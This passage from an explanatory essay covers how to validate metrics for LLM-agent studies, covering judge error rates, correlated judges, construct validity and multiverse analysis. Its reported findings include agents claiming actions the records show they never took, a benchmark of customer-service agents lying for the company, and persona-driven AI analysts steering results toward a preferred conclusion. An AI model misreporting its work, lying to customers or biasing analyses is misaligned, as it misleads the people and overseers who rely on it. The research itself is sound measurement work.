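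Researchers can correct for known error rates by solving the formula for θ. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating those rates from a set of cases with trusted labels. The correction turns 17% and 24% back into 10% and 20%, but applying it to the last row of the table gives 22.9% and 20%, which widens the false gap. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing a correction for different models assumes the judge is equally accurate on all of them. When Li calibrated judges on older versions of coding agents and applied the correction to newer ones, the average error in the comparison rose from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

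### Narrower questions and larger judges

A judge may be more consistent if it answers narrower questions. In *AgentWorld*, Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had teams of 3 to 20 agents carry out tasks in an online role-playing game, such as making a magic staff. Their measure, causal collaboration effectiveness (CCE), is the share of all actions that contributed to success. A judge identifies the actions that completed the task, then works backwards through the rounds and answers yes or no to whether each earlier action helped. In one task, 12 of 27 actions contributed, so the score was 0.44. A program decides whether the team succeeded, and failed tasks score zero.

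Three judges ranked the four models in the same order. The last three columns divide each score by the success rate, which gives the average for successful tasks alone.

| Agent model | Success rate | CCE, GPT-4.1 | CCE, Claude Sonnet 4 | CCE, Llama-4 Maverick | Successes, GPT-4.1 | Successes, Claude Sonnet 4 | Successes, Llama-4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52% | 0.320 | 0.338 | 0.330 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
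| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45% | 0.294 | 0.241 | 0.284 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 36% | 0.206 | 0.221 | 0.224 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek R1-70B | 20% | 0.125 | 0.104 | 0.147 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.74 |

The stable order comes mostly from the success rate, which does not depend on the judge. Among successful tasks, each judge puts a different model first. Shu and colleagues write that Claude Haiku wastes the fewest actions when it succeeds, but this is true only when GPT-4.1 is the judge. One person's labels agreed with GPT-4.1's on 69 of 84 actions, a kappa of 0.64, which would not have met KnownLieBench's standard. The yes-or-no questions may still be better than a rating from 1 to 5, but the comparison of judges did not include such a rating.

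Broad ratings can vary a lot with the model that gives them. Bousetouane, who works for the developer of the evaluation software, used five models of different sizes to evaluate agents for coding, finance and medical triage. The median score out of 10 fell from 7.76 with the smallest evaluator to 6.27 with the largest, though not at every step, and the median for task success fell from 8.27 to 5.00. Bousetouane concludes that larger models judge more strictly. But each evaluator also ran the adversarial conversations it scored, so the larger ones may have tested the agents harder, and not every agent was tested by every evaluator. Having all five models score the same stored conversations, as KnownLieBench did with its judges, would separate strictness from difficulty.

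### Why agreement among judges is weak evidence

Agreement between judges is convincing only if they would not make the same mistakes. Language models learn from similar data by similar methods, which makes them a shared method even when different companies build them. Kohli had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority of 100 people. Errors correlated at 0.39 on average between judges. The formula for correlated choices within a run applies here too, so the panel was worth

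9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% expected from independent judges. Some of these "errors" may be reasonable answers, because a third of the items were ones on which people disagreed most.

More accurate judges are not necessarily more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that GPT, Claude and Grok models were each 91% to 93% accurate at choosing the better of two responses. Their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Adding five weaker open models to a panel of six frontier models raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8 on one dataset and from 2.0 to 3.1 on another. On the first dataset, however, the larger panel's majority vote was less accurate than a majority vote of GPT, Claude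 and Grok alone (91.5% against 93.3%).

A judge may also be too generous to related models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports signs of this and advises checking each pairing of judge and model against known answers. In KnownLieBench's main scores for the incentive condition, which cover only owed cases, GPT-5.1 found no lies by GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.4-mini. It also found almost none by Claude Opus 4.8 and none by GLM-5.2, which are from other model families, so bias toward related models is not needed to explain such low rates. But the re-grading covered only three open-weight models, so it could not rule out this bias for the GPT models. A rate of zero is informative only if the judge catches most lies. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that caught about a fifth of the problems in a deployed agent, and notes that no correction can recover the true rate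 when such a judge reports none.

### Human labels and checkable events

Human labels can expose mistakes that all the judges share and show whether a judge exaggerates differences. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), a judge ranked versions of computer code much as a person did, but the gap it reported was 2.8 times as large. The comparison used one human rater and 20 pairs, so it does not establish which gap was right.

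Human judges are inconsistent too. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that the best models contradicted themselves in nearly a quarter of difficult comparisons between answers, and that people did so in about a third of complex ones. Those comparisons were about quality, and people should be more reliable when they check a claim against a written refund policy, as in KnownLieBench.

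A program can confirm without a judge that an action is missing from the record, but someone still has to decide what the agent claimed. Bousetouane found that on 8 of 50 turns, an agent said it had logged or updated something when the record showed no such action. One of the flagged phrases was "I'll verify", which is only a promise to act.

Checkable events also don't measure lying directly. KnownLieBench uses the system's records to determine whether the customer received the remedy, but an agent can lie and still grant the remedy, or refuse it without lying. GPT-5.1 labelled 30% of the conversations collected to train Llama 3.1 8B as containing a lie, but only 10% ended with the outcome the company preferred. The records are still useful for checking a suspicious result. If they showed that GPT-5.5 granted nearly every remedy customers were owed, a lenient judge would be a less likely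 explanation for its lie rate of zero.

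## Testing a new finding for dependence on its metric

Human labels, system records and extra judges can each expose a faulty score. A researcher with a new finding has to decide when to use them. The order matters, because someone who picks a metric after seeing the results can pick the one that suits them. One workable order is:

1. State the claim and the construct it is about.
2. List the defensible metrics, and exclude the others, before seeing any results.
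3. Check that each metric is reliable.
4. Check that metrics of the same construct agree, and that they agree less with metrics of other constructs.
5. Recompute the effect under every remaining specification, which is one complete set of measurement and analysis choices.
6. Report what changed, and which choice changed it.

An invented study illustrates the steps. Groups of five agents fish from a shared lake. In each round, the agents talk and then each decides how much to catch. A researcher runs 20 groups with a shared noticeboard and 20 without one, and expects the noticeboard to make groups more cooperative.

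### The claim and the list of metrics

"More cooperative" could mean that the average member keeps to the fishing quota more often, or that every member keeps to it in more groups. A researcher making the broad claim has to include metrics for both meanings, but one who cares about only one meaning should state that meaning and drop the metrics for the other.

Researchers also need to explain why they excluded other metrics. Total catch, for example, is a poor metric of cooperation because it can be high whether agents preserve the stock for many rounds or empty the lake at once. The number of friendly messages is a poor metric too, because it measures tone rather than cooperation.

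*When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) shows how much a result can depend on a choice that the claim being tested leaves open. In the study, 150 AI coding agents tested the same six hypotheses on ten years of trading data for one stock-market fund. For the trend in trading volume, the middle half of the estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points a year. Whether an agent measured volume in dollars or in shares explained 95% of the variance, and among agents that made the same choice, the span was at most 0.25 points. For market efficiency, one common statistic gave a median estimate of +1.6% a year when agents took its absolute value and −0.6% when they kept its sign.

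### Reliability

Counting software gives the same number every time it reads the same log, so running it twice adds no information about the group. A better check is to score the odd and even rounds of each run separately and correlate the two scores across runs. If groups that cooperate a lot in odd rounds also do so in even rounds, the metric measures something stable about them. Comparing the first and second halves of a game is less suitable, because cooperation may change as the game goes on. If a judge does the scoring, it should read the odd and even rounds in separate sessions.

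Unreliable metrics correlate weakly even if they measure the same thing. The standard correction estimates how strongly they would correlate without the noise:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of X × reliability of Y).

If the two reliabilities are 0.5 and 0.8 and the observed correlation is 0.40, the corrected one is 0.40/√0.40, or about 0.63.

The correction doesn't improve either metric, and it assumes that their errors are unrelated. If the software and the judge score the same rounds, one unusual round can move both scores, and the corrected correlation will be too high. Correlating one metric's odd rounds with the other's even rounds avoids this. The corrected correlation is also less precise than it looks. With 40 runs, the 95% confidence interval for an observed correlation of 0.40 is 0.10 to 0.63. Dividing both ends by √0.40 gives 0.16 to 1.00, even if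 the reliabilities are known exactly.

### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Campbell and Fiske's matrix combines the checks for reliability, convergence and discrimination. In the fishing study, the researcher could measure both cooperation and influence in two ways, from the logs and with a judge. The log metric for cooperation is the share of catches within the quota. The log metric for influence is how closely members' catches follow one another's from the previous round. The judge reads the conversation and rates the group on both cooperation and influence.

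| | Cooperation, logs | Influence, logs | Cooperation, judge | Influence, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation, logs | (0.80) | | | |
| Influence, logs | 0.15 | (0.75) | | |
| Cooperation, judge | 0.40 | 0.10 | (0.50) | |
| Influence, judge | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.45 | (0.60) |

The numbers in brackets are reliabilities. Measurements from the logs and from the judge correlate at 0.40 for cooperation and 0.20 for influence. Both correlations should be clearly higher than 0.10 and 0.12, the correlations between metrics that share neither a construct nor a method. The correlation for cooperation is, but the one for influence is only slightly higher.

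They should also exceed the correlations between *different* constructs measured by the same method, and the judge fails this test. Its ratings of cooperation and influence correlate at 0.45, so its cooperation rating correlates more strongly with its own influence rating than with the logged catches. Correcting for unreliability raises the correlation between the two ratings to 0.45/√(0.5 × 0.6), or 0.82, so the judge barely distinguishes the two constructs. It may give lively, friendly groups high marks for both. A real connection between cooperation and influence is a less likely explanation, because the two correlate at only 0.15 in the logs.

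The researcher should therefore not use these ratings to support a claim about influence. For cooperation, the researcher should give the judge a narrower task, such as labeling each catch as cooperative or not, given the quota and the agents' promises. The new labels then need the same checks on other runs.

A researcher who compared only the two measures of cooperation would have seen 0.40 and might have stopped there. Researchers often stop that early. Desai and colleagues reviewed 50 measurement tasks and found some attempt at validation for 42, but in 28 of those the researchers assessed only one aspect of validity.

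### Models, conditions and runs

The matrix above compares runs after subtracting each condition's average. The same metrics could correlate very differently across models. Suppose three models keep to the quota in 30%, 50% and 70% of catches, and a judge gives them average ratings of 4, 6 and 8 out of 10. Across models, the two measures are perfectly correlated. Within each model, though, the judge might give lower ratings to the groups that cooperate most, because those groups settle the quota quickly and then stop talking.

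A property that varies greatly between models can make almost any two metrics correlate, as model size does for benchmark scores. Kearns points out that human populations have no equivalent of the scaling laws that link a language model's size to its performance, so methods that work for comparing people's test scores can mislead when applied to models. A larger model may both cooperate more and write more persuasively, which would produce a correlation between cooperation and influence even if neither affects the other.

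Treatments can have a similar effect. An instruction to "be a good teammate" might make agents catch less and sound friendlier, so a judge that gives friendlier agents higher scores would appear to detect cooperation. With only two conditions, each metric has two averages, so the correlation between the metrics across conditions is exactly 1 or −1 if both change.

The check should therefore match the claim. If the claim is that a noticeboard raises cooperation, the metrics need to agree on the difference between the conditions with and without it. If the claim is that one model cooperates more than another, the metrics need to agree across models. A study of four models can hardly test this, because even a correlation of 0.94 between two metrics would not be significant at the 5% level.

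### Twenty-four specifications

A multiverse analysis runs the analysis under every defensible specification and reports all the results. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (Linde, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes four steps: list the decisions that could vary, find legitimate alternatives for each, remove combinations that make no sense, and run the analysis for every remaining combination. Specification-curve analysis, a closely related method, sorts the estimates from smallest to largest, shows the choices behind each, and then tests them as a set.

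Suppose the judge's new labels in the fishing study have passed the checks. The researcher has four metrics based on those labels, three judges and two ways of averaging, which makes 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 specifications. One way of averaging gives every run equal weight. The other weights runs by their number of rounds, which varies because games end early if the fish run out. The numbers below are the noticeboard's effects in percentage points, with each equal-weight result followed by the round-weighted one.

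| Metric | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative catches, all rounds | 12, 10 | 11, 9 | 8, 7 |
| Cooperative catches, last five rounds | 9, 8 | 9, 7 | 6, 5 |
| Members who cooperate in most rounds | 14, 12 | 12, 11 | 9, 8 |
| Rounds in which all five cooperate | −3, −4 | −2, −4 | −5, −6 |

The effect is positive in 18 of the 24 specifications and negative in six, with a median of 8 points. The judge and the averaging rule change the effect's size but not its sign. The metric accounts for 93% of the variance among the estimates, and all six negative ones come from the same metric. The noticeboard seems to make the average member more cooperative but full cooperation rarer, which could happen if one member of each group overfishes when the others hold back.

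Four more choices with two options each would expand the grid from 24 specifications to 384. In *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research*, Cassee and Feldt (2025) took a published code review study that one of them had co-written and varied nine of its decisions, producing 3,072 versions of the analysis. Only six reproduced the published results, and each of the nine decisions could change the outcome.

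Knowing which choice matters is more useful than such a count. Linde, Sun and Chan (2026), in *IPMAN*, propose displaying a multiverse as a decision tree pruned to its most influential choices. For the fishing study, the first branch would separate the unanimity metric from the other three. A reader could then see that the finding depends on what "more cooperative" means and hardly at all on which model was the judge.

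A good report would print the full grid and narrow the claim to something like "the noticeboard raised members' average cooperation but not unanimous cooperation". It would also list the metrics the researcher excluded and explain why.

### Testing the curve as a whole

All 24 estimates come from the same 40 runs, so they are not independent. If the noticeboard groups happened to be unusually cooperative, most of the estimates would rise together. Eighteen positive estimates are therefore weaker evidence than 18 heads in 24 coin tosses, where 18 or more heads would come up only about 1% of the time. If the estimates would correlate at 0.8 over repetitions of the study, the formula for dependent choices gives 24/(1 + 23 × 0.8), or about 1.2 independent results. A fourth judge that behaved like the others would add six positive estimates and two negative ones without any new runs.

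The curve is not a probability distribution either. In *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis*, Saraceno and Calcagnì (2026) do not treat specifications as a random sample of possible analyses or give their frequencies a direct probabilistic meaning. Linde, Sun and Chan warn of an "illusion of probability", in which readers assume that the most frequent estimate is the most likely to be correct. It may be frequent only because the researcher included several similar metrics.

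A shuffling test takes the dependence into account. It works as follows:

1. Before seeing the results, choose one summary of the curve, such as the median of the 24 estimates.
2. Randomly reassign the labels "noticeboard" and "no noticeboard" to the 40 runs, keeping 20 of each. Every run keeps all its data.
3. Recompute all 24 estimates and their median.
4. Repeat this several thousand times, and count how often the shuffled median is at least as far from zero as the real one.

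If 150 of 4,999 shuffles give a median of at least 8 points in either direction, the p-value is (150 + 1)/(4,999 + 1), or about 0.03. The 1 added to each number counts the real arrangement.

The researcher should shuffle labels between whole runs. Shuffling them between individual catches would be pseudoreplication, because it treats catches from the same run as independent, and would usually make the p-value far too small. If each run with a noticeboard is paired with a run without one that has the same random seed and starting conditions, the researcher should swap labels only within pairs. If the metrics have different units, the researcher should first rescale each estimate, for example by dividing it by that metric's standard deviation across runs.

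A small p-value is evidence that the noticeboard changed something these specifications measure. It doesn't show that every specification detects the change, or that the change was in cooperation. The correlation matrix has to support that last claim.

### Dependence on the metric and on the design

Rescoring old logs shows whether a finding depends on the metric, but finding out whether the agents would have behaved differently under another prompt takes new runs. Ye and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma results, for example, depended on the design. Reformatting a persona changed cooperation by 76 percentage points in gpt-5.2 but only about 1 in deepseek-v3.2, with the same metric throughout.

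*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, a follow-up by the same team (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), gives the rates for gpt-5.2 as 98.2% with prose and 23.0% with bullets. For deepseek-v3.2 it reports a statistically significant difference of 7.7 points. The two papers probably don't conflict on this point, because the follow-up gives the *largest* difference among three formats (prose, bullets and a table), while the first paper seems to compare prose with bullets. The measured sensitivity to format can therefore depend on how researchers summarise it.

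The effect in gpt-5.2 also appears in a second metric, average payoff, which fell by 1.48 points per round. But this adds little, because the two metrics are tied together by arithmetic. With the game's payoffs, if c is the cooperation rate and m is the share of rounds in which only one player cooperates, the average payoff is

1 + 2c + 0.5m.

If m stays the same, a fall of 75.2 points in c therefore lowers the payoff by 1.50, so neither metric can be used as an independent check on the other.

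Ye and colleagues propose an audit scheme for dependence on the design. Their list, TRAILS, contains 13 kinds of choice that researchers could vary. Eight change the simulation itself, such as the model, the agents' memory or the network. The other five change only how the simulation presents the same information to the agents, such as the format of a persona or the order of instructions. An accompanying Social Simulation Audit Card has five steps:

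1. State the claim.
2. Select choices to vary, and explain whether each is relevant to the claim.
3. Register the alternatives, and what would count as preserving the claim, before looking at results.
4. Report how much the results changed, with uncertainty.
5. Call the claim robust, scope-limited, implementation-sensitive or inconclusive.

When changing part of a study changes its finding, the interpretation depends on whether that part should affect the finding. The format of a persona should not affect whether agents cooperate, so Ye and colleagues call the claim of stable cooperation implementation-sensitive. In their echo-chamber simulation, they varied how strongly the starting network linked agents with similar opinions. This is a real social condition, so they call the presence of an echo chamber scope-limited, meaning it holds only in some kinds of network.

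That last conclusion depends on the metric. In the least clustered network, 46.2% of interactions were between agents on the same side, and the researchers treated anything below half as mostly cross-group contact. But the network's assortativity was 0.142, and a positive value means more same-side contact than chance would produce. If both metrics used the same three groups (against, neutral and for regulation), the two figures imply that about 37% of interactions would be same-side by chance. Compared with chance, all three networks had an echo chamber and differed only in its strength. Because TRAILS leaves out measurement, anyone who uses the card should add the metric to the list of things to vary.

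Even when two metrics agree, the experiment still needs to be repeated, because metrics calculated from the same runs share any chance variation in those runs. In the first paper, showing gpt-5.2 agents a longer feed significantly strengthened the echo chamber on both metrics. In the follow-up, the change was close to zero on both (0.001 for assortativity and 0.006 for the same-side share). How often agents became active had no significant effect in the first paper but affected both metrics in the follow-up.

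Testing single agents would not be enough either. When gpt-5.2 played against four scripted opponents, switching from prose to bullets changed cooperation by 27 points on average, about a third of the shift when two gpt-5.2 agents played each other. Interaction also magnified the effect in Claude and Gemini but reduced it in DeepSeek.

### Weak specifications

Critics of multiverse analysis argue that poor specifications dilute good ones. In a recent dispute in political science, Ganslmeier and Vlandas ran 3.6 billion regressions and concluded that many well-studied effects were not robust. Auspurg replied that most of the specifications were unjustified, and kept 1,152 of the 92,160 specifications in one of Ganslmeier and Vlandas's applications. Ganslmeier and Vlandas answered that researchers disagree about which specifications are justified.

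Okubo (2026), in *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls*, proposes that researchers handle that disagreement by stating the rival assumptions openly and building a separate multiverse for each. In data on whether union members earn more, the dispute was over whether occupation and industry influence who joins a union or are partly a result of joining. One in five of the pooled specifications gave a negative effect, so the finding looked fragile. But the effect was positive and significant under each of six sets of assumptions that allowed an estimate. Under a seventh, no choice of control variables could identify the effect, so Okubo does not claim that the result holds under all assumptions.

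The same approach works for metrics. In the fishing study, "three quarters of specifications are positive" describes neither kind of cooperation. If each kind had its own curve, the one for average cooperation would be entirely positive and the one for unanimous cooperation entirely negative. Saraceno and Calcagnì likewise require specifications to share a target, or at least to estimate comparable quantities, because otherwise a difference between results may reflect a change of question. Separating the curves answers the worry about dilution if researchers can say which assumption each metric belongs to, but it doesn't show which assumption is right.

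### A grid chosen to suit

A researcher can also choose the grid to get a preferred result. Adding three near-copies of the average cooperation rate to the fishing study would raise the share of positive results from 75% (18 of 24) to 86% (36 of 42). Linde and colleagues, in *Making Uncertainty Visible*, acknowledge that researchers also decide which choices are important, and recommend registering those choices in advance.

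AI analysts make this problem more serious because they can search many specifications with little effort. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026), agents analysed the same survey data on whether immigration affects support for the welfare state. Some had a persona that favoured immigration, others had one that opposed it, and all were told to analyse the data rigorously. The pro-immigration agents tended to report positive effects and the anti-immigration agents negative ones. A smaller gap remained even after the researchers scrambled the data to remove any relationship. Across this and three other questions, 137 of 160 reports passed a methodological review by another AI model.

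The choice of metric was part of the reason. Specifications that counted immigrants already living in a country tended to give negative results, and those that counted new arrivals tended to give positive ones. Pro-immigration agents had about twice the odds of counting new arrivals. The two sides' results were almost the same in the first round of analysis, diverged over ten rounds, and diverged further when the agents picked a final result to report.

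Fixing the target quantity in advance does not prevent agents from reaching different conclusions. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) fixed it for 4,946 analyses of three datasets in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*. Agents told to seek confirmation still supported the hypothesis 34 to 66 percentage points more often than sceptical agents. Those told most strongly to seek confirmation were in effect encouraged to search for significance, and more than half of their analyses failed the study's audit. But personas still shifted the results among the analyses that passed.

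Gao and Xiao divide the work among four AI agents. The first lists the possible choices, the second decides which are valid before any estimate exists, the third runs the analyses, and the fourth checks the code. They applied this to ten published papers for tens of dollars each. The choices most able to overturn a conclusion were mostly missing from the published text. In five of the papers, the data did not support the claim that the result was robust.

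Separating the tasks prevents the person who wants the result from filtering the list, but the filter can still be wrong. In three of the ten papers, it rejected the option the original authors had used for their main result. Human reviewers don't provide a clear standard either, because the statisticians who checked a sample of Miao and colleagues' reports agreed with each other only weakly. A researcher should therefore publish the rejected specifications as well.

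A fixed list can also be incomplete. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) reports that about a third of 1,120 analytic choices recovered from Bertran and colleagues' agents did not fit a prepared list of categories, and that one such choice changed a conclusion. Asking people who expect opposite results to propose metrics would help. Miao and colleagues did something similar when they used pro-immigration, anti-immigration and neutral agents to map the possible analyses.

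They also propose the m-value, a measure of how unusual a reported result is among the acceptable analyses. It is twice the share of analyses whose results are at least as extreme in the same direction. In the fishing study, only one of the 24 specifications gives an effect of 14 points or more, so reporting that result alone would give an m-value of 2/24, or 0.08. When Miao and colleagues compared earlier analyses by human teams with those of the agents, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, although only 5% would if the teams' results were typical of the agents'. Selective reporting could explain the excess, but so could real differences in method, because about a fifth of the human specifications used methods that the agents had not tried. A low m-value is a reason to ask why someone chose an analysis, but not evidence that the analysis is wrong.

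### An error common to every metric

A grid cannot reveal an error that affects all its specifications equally. If three judges all score politeness as cooperation, all 24 estimates can agree and still be wrong. Agreement can also come from copying. When Gao and Xiao showed their agents the five top-rated reports, the agents' estimates moved much closer together, which the researchers attribute largely to imitation. Earlier written reviews by other AI agents had barely changed the disagreement.

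Checking a metric against another tool helps only if someone has tested that tool. Desai and colleagues found eight tasks in which researchers compared a language model's labels with those of an off-the-shelf program. In six of the eight, nobody had validated the program for that task.

A researcher can look for errors shared by all the specifications by creating runs with known answers. In the fishing study, one scripted group could write warm messages about protecting the lake while every member exceeds the quota, and another could keep to the quota but say almost nothing. Any metric of cooperation should score the second group higher. If all 24 specifications favour the first, they share an error, and the noticeboard may only have made the agents more polite. Scripted groups can reveal only the mistakes the researcher thought to test for, so people should also label a random sample of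 the real runs without knowing which groups had the noticeboard.
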